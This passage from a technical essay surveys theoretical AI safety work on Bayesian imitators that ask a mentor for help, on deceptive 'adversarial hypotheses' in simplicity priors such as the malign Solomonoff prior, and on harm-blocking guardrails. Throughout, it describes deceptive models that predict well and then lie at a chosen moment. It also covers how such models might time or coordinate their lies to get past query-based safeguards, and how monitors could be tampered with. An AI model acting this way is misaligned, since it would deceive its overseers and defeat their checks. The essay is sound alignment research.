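If one side leads by more than $\varepsilon$, it would still lead with every adversary removed, so the system does what the harmless hypotheses alone would have chosen. If one side has no support, the honest hypothesis must support the other.

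To count the queries, let $S$ be the total weight of the surviving hypotheses. When the system asks, the two sides differ by at most $\varepsilon$, so the heavier side has at most $(S+\varepsilon)/2$. The answer refutes one whole side, and the survivors can't weigh more than the heavier side did. Each query therefore at least halves the excess $S-\varepsilon$. After about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ queries, $S$ is at most about $2\varepsilon$. Each later query still refutes at least one hypothesis, because the system asks only when both sides have support. Every hypothesis weighs at least $\delta$, so at most about $2\varepsilon/\delta$ of them can be left. The total number of queries is of order

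$$\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 2^{-10}$ and $\delta = 2^{-20}$, the two terms are 10 and 1,024, for a total of about 1,034 queries. Without rounding, the maximum is no more than 1,043. After 20 queries the excess is below $\delta$, so at most 1,024 hypotheses survive, and another 1,023 queries leave only the honest one. Without a limit on the adversaries' weight, the system would have to wait for unanimity, which could take about a million queries.

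How much of this cost adversaries can impose depends on how they divide their weight. A single adversary holding all of $2^{-10}$ costs one query, because its first lie exposes it. If 1,024 adversaries share that weight and lie on different days, they barely move a mixture's forecast, but they cost this system 1,024 queries. (How large $\varepsilon/\delta$ might be in practice, and whether adversaries would err at different times, are separate questions.)

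Real people don't always make the same choice in the same situation, so an adversary could hide by shifting probabilities only slightly. Christiano expects the number of queries in that case to be of order $\varepsilon^2/\delta^2$, which is about a million in the example. Nobody in the discussion proved this. Cohen warned that going from deterministic to random predictions might not be straightforward, because probabilities can shrink towards zero and still have an infinite sum.

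Kosoy's argument also assumes that the harmless hypotheses are safe to follow in any combination, which Kosoy later questioned. A sequence of actions can be dangerous even if each action comes from some harmless hypothesis. Suppose a doctor can prescribe three medicines, and any two are safe together but taking all three is deadly. Three harmless hypotheses each have about a third of the weight, and each predicts a different pair. Two of the three hypotheses favour each medicine, so the system follows the majority on each one and prescribes all three without asking for help.

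The rule of Cohen and colleagues avoids this by allowing an action only when every plausible hypothesis allows it. In the example it would ask at most twice and then follow the honest hypothesis. Their theorem also covers whole plans, since $B$ can be a sequence of actions. But the mechanic's ten skipped inspections show that a plan made of ordinary choices can still become much more likely. Kosoy suggests replacing the assumption about combinations with the assumption that any dangerous strategy takes a long description, even given a description of the demonstrator.

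### Asking in unfamiliar situations

Keeping weights for every hypothesis is often impractical. In their paper on avoiding catastrophe, Plaut and colleagues instead let the agent decide when to ask by measuring how far the current situation is from earlier ones. The agent tries to maximise its chances of avoiding catastrophe but never observes them. Its only feedback is what its mentor would do, which it learns by asking.

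They first prove that this is hopeless in general. Suppose each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a small risk, and nothing learned in one section helps in another.

In a game with a million rounds, 10,000 queries and 100,000 sections, at least 90% of the sections never receive a query, so the agent has to guess in them and is wrong half the time. If a wrong guess carries an average risk of one in 400,000, the agent has only about a one-third chance of surviving the game, although the mentor would certainly survive. With 100 million rounds, 100,000 queries and a suitable number of sections, the agent's chance of survival drops to about 2%. In the worst case, any agent whose query rate falls to zero becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe as the game gets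 longer.

Plaut and colleagues address this problem by assuming that lessons carry over between similar situations, which they call local generalization. Under this assumption, using the mentor's action for situation $x'$ in situation $x$, instead of the mentor's action for $x$, lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most $L$ times the distance between $x$ and $x'$. In their example, if a doctor may safely ignore a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, an otherwise similar 3.1 mm spot is probably harmless too. The agent doesn't need to know $L$, but it must be able to measure the distances between situations.

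Their algorithm runs Hedge on a set of candidate policies and updates the weights after occasional random queries. Before taking the action proposed by the policy that Hedge picks, the agent checks whether the mentor has ever taken that action in a nearby situation, and asks for help if not. A policy that proposes an unusual action in a familiar situation therefore triggers a query, even if it holds most of the weight.

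Hedge limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance check limits how much harm each can do. With the queries, no unassisted mistake matters much, even though the problem is high-stakes. For example, if the agent makes 10,000 mistakes and each adds at most one in ten million to the risk, the total added risk is at most 0.1%.

Total regret and the query rate both approach zero as the planned length of the game grows, provided that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The proof covers two cases:

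- The class has finite Littlestone dimension, which means that a good learner makes only a limited number of mistakes even if an adversary chooses every situation.
- The class has finite VC dimension, which means that it can't produce every pattern of yes-or-no answers on arbitrarily large sets of situations. The adversary may then choose only the probabilities of the next situation, and can't concentrate them on a few cases.

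If $n$ numbers describe a situation, the regret in both cases is of order $T^{-1/(2n+1)}\log T$ over $T$ rounds. The mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe in any round must stay above some fixed positive level, but the mentor doesn't have to be perfect. Plaut and colleagues add that perhaps people should not use AI for applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe.

### When an action changes what comes next

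Avoiding catastrophe is not enough for an agent that also has to achieve something. An untried action might lead to permanent success or permanent ruin, and an agent without help cannot tell which. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

An agent in Hell would count as successful under ordinary regret, since nothing it could do there would help. Plaut and colleagues therefore use a form of policy regret in which the mentor and the agent start from the same point. If the mentor enters Heaven and the agent enters Hell, the agent's regret is $T-1$, almost the maximum.

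They prove that an agent that avoids catastrophe well enough also earns nearly as much reward as its mentor. Each departure from the mentor's actions has some chance of putting the agent on a worse path, where it loses at most one unit of reward per round. Policy regret is therefore at most $T+1$ times the expected total of those chances. That total shrinks as $T$ grows, so the average regret per round approaches zero. The proof covers infinitely many possible situations, under the same kinds of assumptions as before.

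The upper bounds on regret and on the number of queries are both of order $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The table shows the largest share of rounds that can involve queries under this bound, ignoring constant factors.

| Numbers needed to describe a situation | One million rounds | One trillion rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 53% | 28% |
| 100 | 93% | 87% |

An agent in a complicated world could thus spend almost its whole life asking for help. It starts with no knowledge and has to explore possible situations through queries. Plaut and colleagues expect that data collected beforehand would help a lot. Their algorithm also has to measure perfectly how familiar a situation is, but recognising unfamiliar inputs reliably is still an open problem.

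Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, return to Bayesian mixtures and give the agent a reason to avoid novelty. The agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its hypotheses allow for a reward as low as $-L$. After a long run of good rewards, the agent can gain little from trying something new and could lose a great deal. Whenever its expected value falls to $-1$ or below, a mentor takes over. With $L = 1{,}000$, this happens at the latest when the agent assigns a probability of about 0.2% to permanent disaster. The mentors also take control at random times, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from them.

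The mixture contains every computable environment, so for any event that has never happened, it includes hypotheses in which the reward is $-L$ forever after that event. No past data can rule these hypotheses out. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if a $K$-bit program can recognise the event, and $L$ is at least $2^{K+C}$ for a certain constant $C$, the agent never triggers the event by its own choice until a mentor has done so.

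The expected number of times that this caution hands control to a mentor is at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac{1}{w},$$

where $w$ is the prior weight of the true environment and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. The prior weight enters only through a logarithm, which may seem to contradict Christiano's example. But the cost also grows with $L$, and $L$ has to double for each extra bit in the description of the event. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $w = 2^{-20}$ and $L = 2^{20}$, enough for an event of 20 bits if we ignore $C$, the limit is about 1.5 billion handovers.

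Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent is not computable and that it treats welcome novelties like dangerous ones. The agent can't be the first to reach a good result that needs more skill than any mentor has. It might also build a successor that lacks the same restraint and that a mentor might be unable to stop.

### Waiting, and mentors who make mistakes

All these methods assume that asking for help is safe, which Kosoy lists as an assumption that people should question. A car that meets an unfamiliar obstacle at high speed can't wait for advice, so a backup driver has to be ready to take the wheel. A town that waits for an expert while the river rises may lose the hours it needed to evacuate.

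Christiano worries that whatever confuses one cautious system could confuse all the others, so that they all halt at once. Kosoy would avoid depending on huge numbers of supervised machines and start with a single AI project that studies how to organise the world safely.

People also tire of answering queries. Cohen writes that an adversary whose every lie would trigger a query can keep telling the truth and hope that the operators quietly raise $\alpha$ after a huge number of questions. If they raise it far enough, the honest hypothesis no longer counts as plausible and the adversary can act freely.

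The mentor's own errors are harder to deal with, because the guarantees compare the system with the mentor. If the mentor has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, a perfect imitator has the same chance. Adding mentors doesn't necessarily help. In Ebtekar and Cohen's design, more mentors give the agent more skills to learn from, but an event loses its protection as soon as any one of them triggers it. The mentor's task is easier than that of a censor who must block every dangerous action, because the mentor only needs to know one safe action.

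A merely unskilled mentor is less of a problem than an unsafe one. According to Plaut and colleagues, Kosoy showed in 2019 that an agent can eventually outperform its mentor and approach the best possible reward, provided the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. That result assumes finitely many situations and hypotheses.

*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) treats an expert's answer as information that the system can correct before using. The system learns which answers are worth requesting and how to correct them, and the paper's regret bound includes the errors it makes while learning. These corrections can remove a mentor's consistent biases, such as a habit of overestimating the river's level. But the system learns them from earlier cases, so it may have none when the mentor is wrong about a kind of disaster that has never happened before.

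## How much prior weight adversarial hypotheses could hold

The danger of a single lie and how much help the learner must ask for both depend much more on the ratio of the adversaries' total prior weight to the honest hypothesis's than on the absolute weights. In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano guesses that the correct model of a person has a prior weight below $2^{-10^{14}}$. But once ordinary data have eliminated the poor predictors, the honest hypothesis and the competent adversaries still have roughly the relative weights they started with.

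### What one bit is worth

A simplicity prior gives a hypothesis a weight proportional to $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length in bits of a program that computes it. If the honest program is $b$ bits longer than an adversarial one, the adversarial hypothesis gets $2^b$ times as much weight as the honest one.

| Honest program compared with the adversary | Adversarial weight ÷ honest weight | Forecaster's probability for the truth when the adversary lies | Queries that adversaries with this total weight could force |
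|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits shorter | one in a million | 99.9999% | none |
| Same length | 1 | 50% | about 1 |
| 10 bits longer | 1,024 | 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| 20 bits longer | about a million | one in a million | about a million |
| 100 bits longer | about $10^{30}$ | one in $10^{30}$ | about $10^{30}$ |

The last column applies Kosoy's rule for asking and assumes that the adversaries split their weight as finely as the rule allows.

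### The price of a delayed lie

An adversary that copies the honest hypothesis until a preset step pays extra bits to describe the step and the lie. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, work out this price for a lie that starts after some event $E$ instead of at a fixed time. Their construction takes any hypothesis and adds a switch. After $E$, the new hypothesis predicts the actions of an agent that pursues a goal $U$. The extra length is at most

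$$\Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(z) + d,$$

where $K$ is the length of the shortest description, $z$ is a number that the program needs to find a good enough plan, and $d$ is a small constant for the code that joins the parts. If $\Delta$ is 40 bits, the adversary starts with at least about a trillionth of the original hypothesis's weight.

More data can't lower that share before $E$ happens, and simple triggers don't run out quickly. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

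However, adversaries of this kind can't outweigh the hypothesis they copy, no matter how many there are. Suppose the joining code takes 10 bits and no description is the beginning of another. By Kraft's inequality, the weights of all possible triggers and lies then sum to at most 1, so the adversaries built this way together have at most $2^{-10}$, about a thousandth, of the honest hypothesis's weight.

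Such a small share hardly changes a forecast, but it can still matter if another system searches for it. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues consider an agent that maximises reward under a limit on how far its behaviour may depart from a mixture's predictions of what a trusted person would do. Switching permanently to the adversary's plan after $E$ uses at most $\Delta$ bits of that limit, however long the agent then runs. An agent with a lifetime limit of 40 bits could therefore do things that the person would never do.

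### A simpler way to the same predictions

An adversary that outweighs the honest hypothesis has to reach the same predictions with a shorter program. Christiano argues that simulated agents could produce such a program. An honest description of a camera's data has to specify the laws of physics and then pick out one camera in the universe, which takes many bits. A short program could instead run a different universe, with simple laws, in which intelligent beings evolve. These beings might realise that someone elsewhere could be using a simplicity prior to make important decisions, and want to influence those decisions. They could simulate such decision-makers and make their own universe's output match the data the decision-makers see. If the whole program is shorter than the honest one, it gets more weight, and the beings can change the output when a decision they care about comes up.

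Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) explains why the lie adds no bits in this case. The program describes only a universe, and the beings in it decide for themselves to predict well and deceive later. Xu guesses that such a universe takes between 10 and 1,000 bytes to describe. If only one decision in 1,000 is important to the beings, they can also concentrate on those decisions and give each one 1,000 times as much probability, which is worth 10 bits. Xu thinks they could gain another 20 to 30 bits by concentrating on predictors whose version of the prior favours the beings' own universe.

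Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, object that the beings do no useful work. They compare three explanations of a set of data about human behaviour:

| Explanation | What the program has to specify |
|---|---|
| Plain physics | How Earth works, and where on Earth the data come from |
| Random choice of an important world | What makes a world important and open to manipulation, which such world Earth is, and where on Earth the data come from |
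| Simulated beings | A universe whose beings choose to broadcast data from such worlds, which such world Earth is, and where on Earth the data come from |

The beings also have to find the right place on Earth, so the need to locate the data gives their explanation no advantage. The random choice and the simulated beings differ only in how the program arrives at the idea of an important world. Cohen and Hutter think it is simpler to define that idea directly than to describe beings who will act on it, especially since the scheme uses a lot of the beings' resources and they can never check whether it worked. They add that if the simulation were the simpler explanation, people should believe it about their own lives.

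Cole Wyeth used to hold a similar view, which he revised in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). He had assumed that a universal prior weights hypotheses correctly, so people should take a simulation seriously if the prior gives it substantial weight. People know that any predictor of our universe is a physical part of it, and he now thinks the prior leaves this out. Solomonoff's predictor has no built-in assumption that it runs on a computer. Without that assumption, its data might come from the inside of a star or from a cloud of dust, so it needs bits to specify that they come from a sensor attached to a machine. The beings don't need bits for most of that information, because they only want to influence decision-makers.

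So Wyeth asks whether the laws of the beings' universe take more bits to describe than the location of our planet and its predictor. He can't tell. He adds that their universe would have to produce intelligent life fairly early, because a very late date may take many bits to specify. The beings would also have to care a great deal about other universes and have enough computing power to simulate them.

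Wyeth also expects the threat to fade. A hypothesis about beings who intervene must include a description of when they do it. There are only about a million descriptions shorter than 20 bits, so in a billion steps, at most about one step in 1,000 can have one that short. Steps with short descriptions therefore become rare, and the predictor should eventually learn that nobody is intervening. This could still take many years, with the greatest risk around important moments. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice.

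Another objection is that the prior is uncomputable. *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024) points out that beings inside a computable universe can't run the prior or simulate anyone who does. A commenter replies that a malign hypothesis only needs a more efficient algorithm than the predictor that contains it, and that different algorithms for the same problem often differ greatly in efficiency. This reply applies to a real predictor, which could only approximate the prior.

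### Can a part be longer than the whole?

In the 2021 discussion, Cohen's best guess was that the honest hypothesis needs fewer bits than an effective adversary, because an adversary has to compute the truth and then decide when and how to lie. The part that computes the truth is itself a hypothesis, and it should be shorter than the whole.

Christiano replied that a part of a computation can have a longer description than the whole. A program can generate and run a second program that is much longer than itself. Xu gives the example of an invented version of Python in which programmers must type every letter and digit ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write almost any program in that language is to put ordinary Python code in quotation marks and run it. An adversary might likewise be a short description of a reasoner that works out a long and accurate model of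 a person.

Cohen's argument can still succeed if the reasoning that finds the model also works without the adversary around it. Christiano agreed that everything depends on this step, and said that if it works, a designer can just use the simplest model. Cohen said he mainly expected this and studied safeguards in case he was wrong.

Evan Hubinger, another AI alignment researcher, explained why the reasoner might be a shorter program with a bad goal. Suppose two programs use the same planning method and differ only in their goals. Their lengths then differ by about as much as the lengths of their goals. A deceptive planner with almost any goal will predict well during training in order to gain influence later, so its goal can be very simple, whereas an honest planner needs the right goal. Kosoy answered that rewarding accurate predictions is not a complicated goal. That is more plausible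 for a system that only predicts than for one with many different duties.

Even a tiny difference in length could make the number of queries impractical. Christiano imagines models of a trillion bits and says he wouldn't be surprised if the honest model were 100 bits longer than an effective adversary. That difference is one part in ten billion, but it gives the adversary about $10^{30}$ times the weight. If the number of queries grew in proportion to that ratio, a system making a billion queries a second would need about 40 trillion years.

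A single adversary still causes only one query, however large its lead. But if an adversarial program is 100 bits shorter than the honest one, 100 bits can be added to it, as Christiano noted, so there should be around $2^{100}$ adversaries no longer than the honest program. They could use the extra bits to choose different days on which to lie.

### Changing the prior

Kosoy proposed removing the adversaries' advantage from the prior itself. The advantage comes from "bridge rules", the part of a hypothesis that connects its physics to the predictor's data, for example by picking out the camera. Simulated beings shorten this part because they look for cameras that matter. Kosoy's prior therefore draws each hypothesis in two stages:

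1. It draws a program in the usual way, with short programs more likely. This program supplies the physics.
2. It draws a random automaton, a simple machine with a finite number of internal states, and passes the program's output through it. The number of states is large on average. The automaton supplies the bridge rules.

The new prior gives every hypothesis a large automaton, whether or not the hypothesis needs one, so a shortcut to the camera should no longer be an advantage. This changes the prior by only a constant factor, but that may be enough because, as Kosoy notes, the adversaries' advantage is also only a constant factor.

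Christiano had tried something similar and found a possible loophole. A giant universe could run every possible computation, and the bridge rules could then pick out the wanted one without using extra bits. Kosoy calculated that the loophole doesn't work with random automata. The chance that a large random automaton contains the machinery to pick out a particular program of $n$ bits is far below $2^{-n}$, so writing the program out directly would take fewer bits.

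Christiano worries more broadly that any prior someone writes down will leave "a gap that an attacker can exploit". Bridge rules are only one way a prior can be predictably wrong. The designer also has to choose a programming language and decide how a predictor should reason from the fact that it exists. Christiano would prefer a predictor that reasons as well as any attacker among its hypotheses. If the attackers noticed that certain decisions matter more, the predictor would notice too and adjust its beliefs.

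Kosoy was more optimistic and doubted that every gap is exploitable. A biased prior favours attackers from universes that fit its bias. Those attackers will tend to share the bias and target universes that also fit it, where the honest hypothesis gets extra weight too. Most errors in the prior would then raise or lower the weights of the attackers' hypothesis and the honest one together, leaving their ratio about the same. The effects on the two weights would have to match very closely, since a 100-bit difference would ruin the guarantee.

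Xu discusses two other changes. The first penalises programs that take a long time to run, because a civilisation needs an enormous amount of computation before it can predict anything. This might still fail against a universe with very fast beings. Kosoy also expects the problem to arise for any powerful learner that prefers simple explanations and describes the world only through its own observations. The second change lets precise historical data determine which programming language the prior uses, so the beings would have to simulate that history in detail to find out which version of the prior they face.

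### Would the adversaries lie on the same day?

The harm a group of adversaries can do also depends on when they lie. They do the most harm to a mixture by lying on the same day, and to a system that asks for help by lying on different days.

Suppose 1,024 adversaries face operators who will answer only 1,000 questions. If each adversary lies on a different day, the answers expose the first 1,000, and the last 24 can then lie unchecked. Cohen describes spreading out the lies as a public good for adversaries, because each would benefit if the others did it, but none has a reason to be among the first 1,000. He expects many of them to lie at the same especially valuable moment, when one question could expose them all.

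Christiano doubts that competent adversaries would crowd together like this. If the system is 99.99% likely to notice a lie at the most valuable moment, an adversary would do better to lie at a less valuable moment with less scrutiny. He compares the adversaries to firms that can each sell in one of many countries. A firm would avoid the most attractive country if competition had removed all the profit there.

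Christiano also estimates how much harm the operators should expect. Suppose there are a billion competent adversaries, the operators will answer a billion questions, and whatever the adversaries gain the operators lose. The operators should then lose at least as much as they would from a lie at the billionth-best opportunity. If they lost less, some adversary must have overlooked one of the best billion opportunities at a time when the system wasn't going to ask a question. Because the system may ask at random, he also gives a version with two billion adversaries. At least one of the best two billion opportunities then has at most a 50% chance of triggering a question, so the expected loss is at least half the harm from the two-billionth-best. He says the argument is not fully formal.

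Cohen answers that the system doesn't have to guess which moments are dangerous, because a lie triggers a question as long as the honest hypothesis counts as plausible. Cohen also wants to limit the long-run share of steps on which the system asks a question, not the total number of questions, so delaying the adversaries can count as a success.

This answer is right for the algorithm that Cohen et al. defined, which has no limit on the number of questions it can ask. Christiano's estimate becomes relevant when the operators set a fixed limit, or lose patience and make the system less cautious.

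Hubinger thought deceptive models might cooperate by waiting until the honest hypothesis had dropped out of the set the system consults. Cohen replied that models in a mixture play only once and have no causal contact, so a model that defects benefits from the others' cooperation as much as one that cooperates. Models designed to cooperate anyway would need longer descriptions, which would reduce their weight. A low enough plausibility threshold also makes the honest hypothesis very unlikely to drop out, whether or not the models cooperate.

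Another participant, Ofer, suggested that cooperation might not be necessary. A model might prefer another deceptive model taking control to a 0.1% chance of taking control itself and a 99.9% chance that the operators end the experiment. It would then have a reason to go first for the others' benefit. Cohen thought this possible for a few models but expected most to see little value in a world that another random model controlled.

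Simulated civilisations might find it easier to share influence. Xu imagines 100 of them with equal weight and conflicting aims, each with a 1% chance of trying to affect any given decision. About 37% of decisions would then have exactly one civilisation trying to affect them, and another 37% would have none. Each civilisation would get its share without the others cancelling its efforts. This requires every civilisation to keep to the plan without being able to observe the others. Wyeth points out that civilisations in computable universes may find it difficult even to reason about one another.

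### Experts that speak only at some steps

Both honest experts and adversaries may predict at some steps and stay silent at others. Learning theorists call these sleeping experts. A river forecaster might use one for snowmelt and another for summer storms.

In a post they updated in February 2026, Chiang and Wyeth ask how well a simplicity-based mixture can use such experts. They suppose that expert $\nu_1$ covers the first stretch of a sequence, $\nu_2$ the next, and so on. For a mixture that has a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that lets predictors reason about others as powerful as themselves, they prove that the total log loss in bits is at most

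$$\sum_i \left[\text{loss of } \nu_i \text{ on its own stretch} + K(\nu_i)\right] + K(\text{switching times}),$$

plus a constant. This holds for every possible sequence. With two experts of 300 bits each and switching times that take 40 bits to describe, the mixture finishes at most about 640 bits behind the pair of specialists, however long the stretches are.

For Solomonoff's ordinary predictor, Chiang and Wyeth prove only a weaker version, in which each expert ignores everything before its own stretch. They haven't proved that the stronger version fails for this predictor, although earlier results indicate that it fails for an endless series of switches.

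Their formula also gives the description length of a delayed lie, which is a schedule that uses an honest expert first and a lying one later. Schedules help the honest side too, because the forecaster can combine several narrow honest experts instead of needing one program that predicts everything well. However, each expert adds to the total length, so the combination could still lose to an adversary that derives all their skills from one short program.

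### What a proof would have to show

None of these arguments proves a limit on the ratio. A proof along Cohen's lines would show how to turn any adversarial program into an honest one that predicts equally well and is at most $c$ bits longer. If no two adversaries led to the same honest program, their total weight would be at most $2^c$ times the total honest weight. If many adversaries led to the same honest program, the proof would also have to limit their combined weight. The constant $c$ would have to be small, since each extra bit doubles the bound on the ratio.

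Kosoy suggests a related principle for learning algorithms. If a learner finds a hypothesis that finds another hypothesis, the learner should find that other one too. An adversary that knew the truth would then lead the learner to it. Kosoy considers the principle plausible but doesn't know how to prove it.

Any such theorem also has to specify how it encodes hypotheses. Koen Holtman, another participant, considers a set of planners that differ only in their reward functions. Many reward functions have shorter descriptions than the one the human demonstrator follows, so weighting by length would favour the wrong planners. Holtman concludes that honest hypotheses can't be shorter under every encoding, though they may be under some. Changing the programming language can alter the difference between two programs' lengths by as much as the length of a program that translates between the languages,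 which could easily exceed 100 bits.

Finally, the proof would have to cover predictors with limited computing power. A commenter under Wyeth's post suggests considering only programs below a set length and running time. The usual bound on total loss still holds relative to the best of those programs. Another commenter replies that the time limit would usually exclude the true physics of our universe, because simulating it takes far too long. The search might then settle on a program that is an efficient learner, possibly with its own goals. The loss bound would not stop that program from waiting for the right moment to make a false prediction.

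## Applying the bounds to trained AI systems

The theorems describe a forecaster that keeps a weight for every hypothesis. Developers instead train large AI systems by starting with a neural network with random parameters and using gradient descent to adjust them on examples. The network has only one set of parameters at a time, and training does not keep earlier sets as weighted hypotheses. If the network predicts well for years and then gives a deceptive forecast on an important day, there is no rival hypothesis whose forecast could reveal the deception.

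### One network instead of many hypotheses

Hubinger raised this objection in the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. He first thought that Cohen had assumed away the problem by treating the trained model as a perfect Bayesian. He dropped that criticism once he saw that Bayes' rule represented the training process, which selects among models. He still doubts that developers will use such a process, because he expects gradient descent to make better use of any amount of computing power than a method that tracks a huge population of hypotheses. If gradient descent resembles Bayesian learning at all, he thinks it resembles picking the single most probable hypothesis.

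Cohen points out that if a forecaster follows only the leading hypothesis, its errors can grow in proportion to $1/w$, where $w$ is the honest hypothesis's prior weight, while a full mixture's errors grow with the logarithm of $1/w$. Suppose 999 adversaries and one honest hypothesis start with equal weight, and each adversary lies on a different day. If the forecaster follows each adversary on the day it lies, it makes 999 mistakes, while a majority vote of the same hypotheses would make at most one. The leading hypothesis can also give the truth a probability of zero, and the forecaster then has no other hypotheses to offset it.

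Kosoy sees no sharp line between gradient descent and Bayesian learning, and thinks any learner that does well with a reasonable amount of data must approximate Bayesian learning to some extent. On this view, researchers still need to prove a bound for such a learner and find a way to measure its confidence. Developers could train many networks from different random starting points and check whether they agree. They could also train one network on invented worlds and let it choose between making a forecast and asking a question. In Kosoy's sketch, the network earns slightly more reward for an accurate forecast than for a question, and receives a large penalty for greatly overstating the probability of some outcome. Hubinger replied that nothing guarantees the network will pursue that reward. He also doubts that a network trained only on invented worlds could compete with one trained on real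 data.

Cohen replies that general intelligence requires comparing many hypotheses, so a search good enough to produce it should come across any model a person could think of. Hubinger answers that evolution produced intelligent predictors without being an intelligent predictor itself. Similarly, gradient descent could find a network that compares many hypotheses internally, without comparing many networks itself. The safeguard needs access to the alternative hypotheses, which it doesn't have if they are inside a single network. Cohen accepts that neural networks lack the error bounds his method relies on, and claims a solution only for idealised Bayesian reasoning.

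Christiano also objects that efficient algorithms probably run one hypothesis most of the time, so a safeguard that has to run many hypotheses multiplies the compute needed for every prediction. He puts the multiplier at about the ratio of adversarial to honest weight, which he thinks could be $2^{100}$ or more.

### Networks that make the same mistakes

Training several networks helps only if they fail in different cases. Hubinger cited evidence that networks from the same training process behave very similarly, and more so as they get larger. Another participant worried that the networks in an ensemble would share odd errors because they have the same built-in biases and learn from the same misleading patterns in the data. That participant would still trust an ensemble more than a single model. Cohen agreed that the errors may be correlated.

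Suppose each of 20 networks errs in 1% of cases. If the errors were independent, all 20 would err together about once in $10^{40}$ cases. But if a tenth of each network's errors come from a flaw they all share, they err together in at least 0.1% of cases, and training another thousand networks with the same flaw doesn't lower that figure. In that case, unanimous agreement is weak evidence of safety.

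### Which regret bounds cover neural networks

Developers can build an explicit Bayesian mixture out of neural networks. The log-loss theorem holds for any kind of expert, including one that keeps learning, so if the mixture starts with 20 equally weighted networks, its total log loss over all predictions is at most $\ln 20$, or 3.0 nats, above that of the best network. Developers can also add a simple predictor that they trust. If that predictor starts with 10% of the weight, the mixture's total loss is at most 2.3 nats above the predictor's, whatever the networks predict.

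The standard regret bound for gradient descent doesn't cover a single network, because the network's loss isn't convex. Good results on ordinary data can't replace that bound, since they don't establish a limit that holds for sequences an adversary chooses.

Even a proved bound would cover only a network that keeps learning. If developers freeze its parameters at release, the network can still adapt within a conversation, but it doesn't carry what it learns into the next one. It can therefore repeat the same mistake in every conversation, and its regret then grows in proportion to the number of conversations.

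### A ceiling on the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, uses posterior weights to check each action before an AI system takes it. The paper compares the hypotheses, which it calls theories, to the members of a committee. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. If that member is in a minority, the committee's average estimate of the risk could be far too low. The highest estimate is always at least as high as the correct member's, so a cautious committee would act on the highest.

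The members aren't equally credible, so the guardrail considers only plausible theories, using the same threshold $\alpha$ as the imitator that asks for help. For example:

| | Posterior weight | Probability that the action causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| Theory A | 90% | 0.1% |
| Theory B | 9% | 2% |
| Theory C | 1% | 60% |
| Weighted average | | 0.87% |
| Highest plausible estimate, $\alpha = 0.05$ | | 2% |
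| Highest plausible estimate, $\alpha = 0.005$ | | 60% |

If the designer accepts risks of up to 1%, the average lets the action through and both versions of the guardrail block it.

As with the imitator, the true theory stays plausible forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$, where $w$ is its prior weight. As long as it does, the highest plausible estimate is at least the true probability of harm for every action. The observations don't have to be independent, but the true theory must be in the set. On the day of the lie in the river example, the risk of staying would be 100% under the honest hypothesis, so the guardrail would block that choice even though the adversary had 1,024 times the weight.

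The limit thus applies to each decision separately, and a good record doesn't help an adversary get a dangerous action approved. But the permitted risks add up. A system that takes 25 actions with a 10% risk each has a 93% chance of causing harm at least once.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a small game. An agent repeatedly chooses among ten options, each described by ten yes-or-no features. A hidden list determines which features increase the reward, and all 1,024 possible lists are equally likely at first. If a single reward exceeds a threshold, the game "explodes" and ends, so the options likely to give the largest rewards are also the most dangerous.

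Over 10,000 games of up to 25 steps, the results depended strongly on $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ was very small, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little reward. When $\alpha$ was near 1, the guardrail blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the plain weighted average, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

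With 1,024 equally likely lists, the theorem guarantees a 95% success rate only if $\alpha$ is below about 0.00005, and it guarantees nothing once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.001. In the tests with larger values of $\alpha$, the ceiling held much more often than the theorem guarantees, but this good overall record came from the less dangerous actions. When an action's true risk was 50%, the guardrail with a large $\alpha$ usually underestimated it.

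The main drawback is that an adversarial theory can block a harmless action by predicting disaster, although it can't get a dangerous action approved. Refusing the action produces no evidence about what would have happened, so the false prediction may never be refuted. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem and suggest letting a mentor demonstrate harmless actions.

The guardrail also depends on a reliable record of past harm. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when the monitoring system records harm. They make the same predictions until someone tampers with the monitor, after which the false records favour the wrong theory. The guardrail can help before the first tampering, while both theories are still plausible, provided the true theory counts tampering as harm.

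Computing exact posterior weights for realistic theories is infeasible, and Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to estimate them. Finding the plausible theories is even harder than estimating the weights. A trained estimator will also make errors, and the agent it supervises might learn to exploit them.

### Staying close to an imitator

Developers often train a language model to imitate human text and then use reinforcement learning to make it earn higher scores from a reward system. To stop it from exploiting flaws in the reward, they penalise it for moving away from the imitator. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $\beta$ is the imitator's,

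$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(\text{actions})}{\beta(\text{actions})}\right].$$

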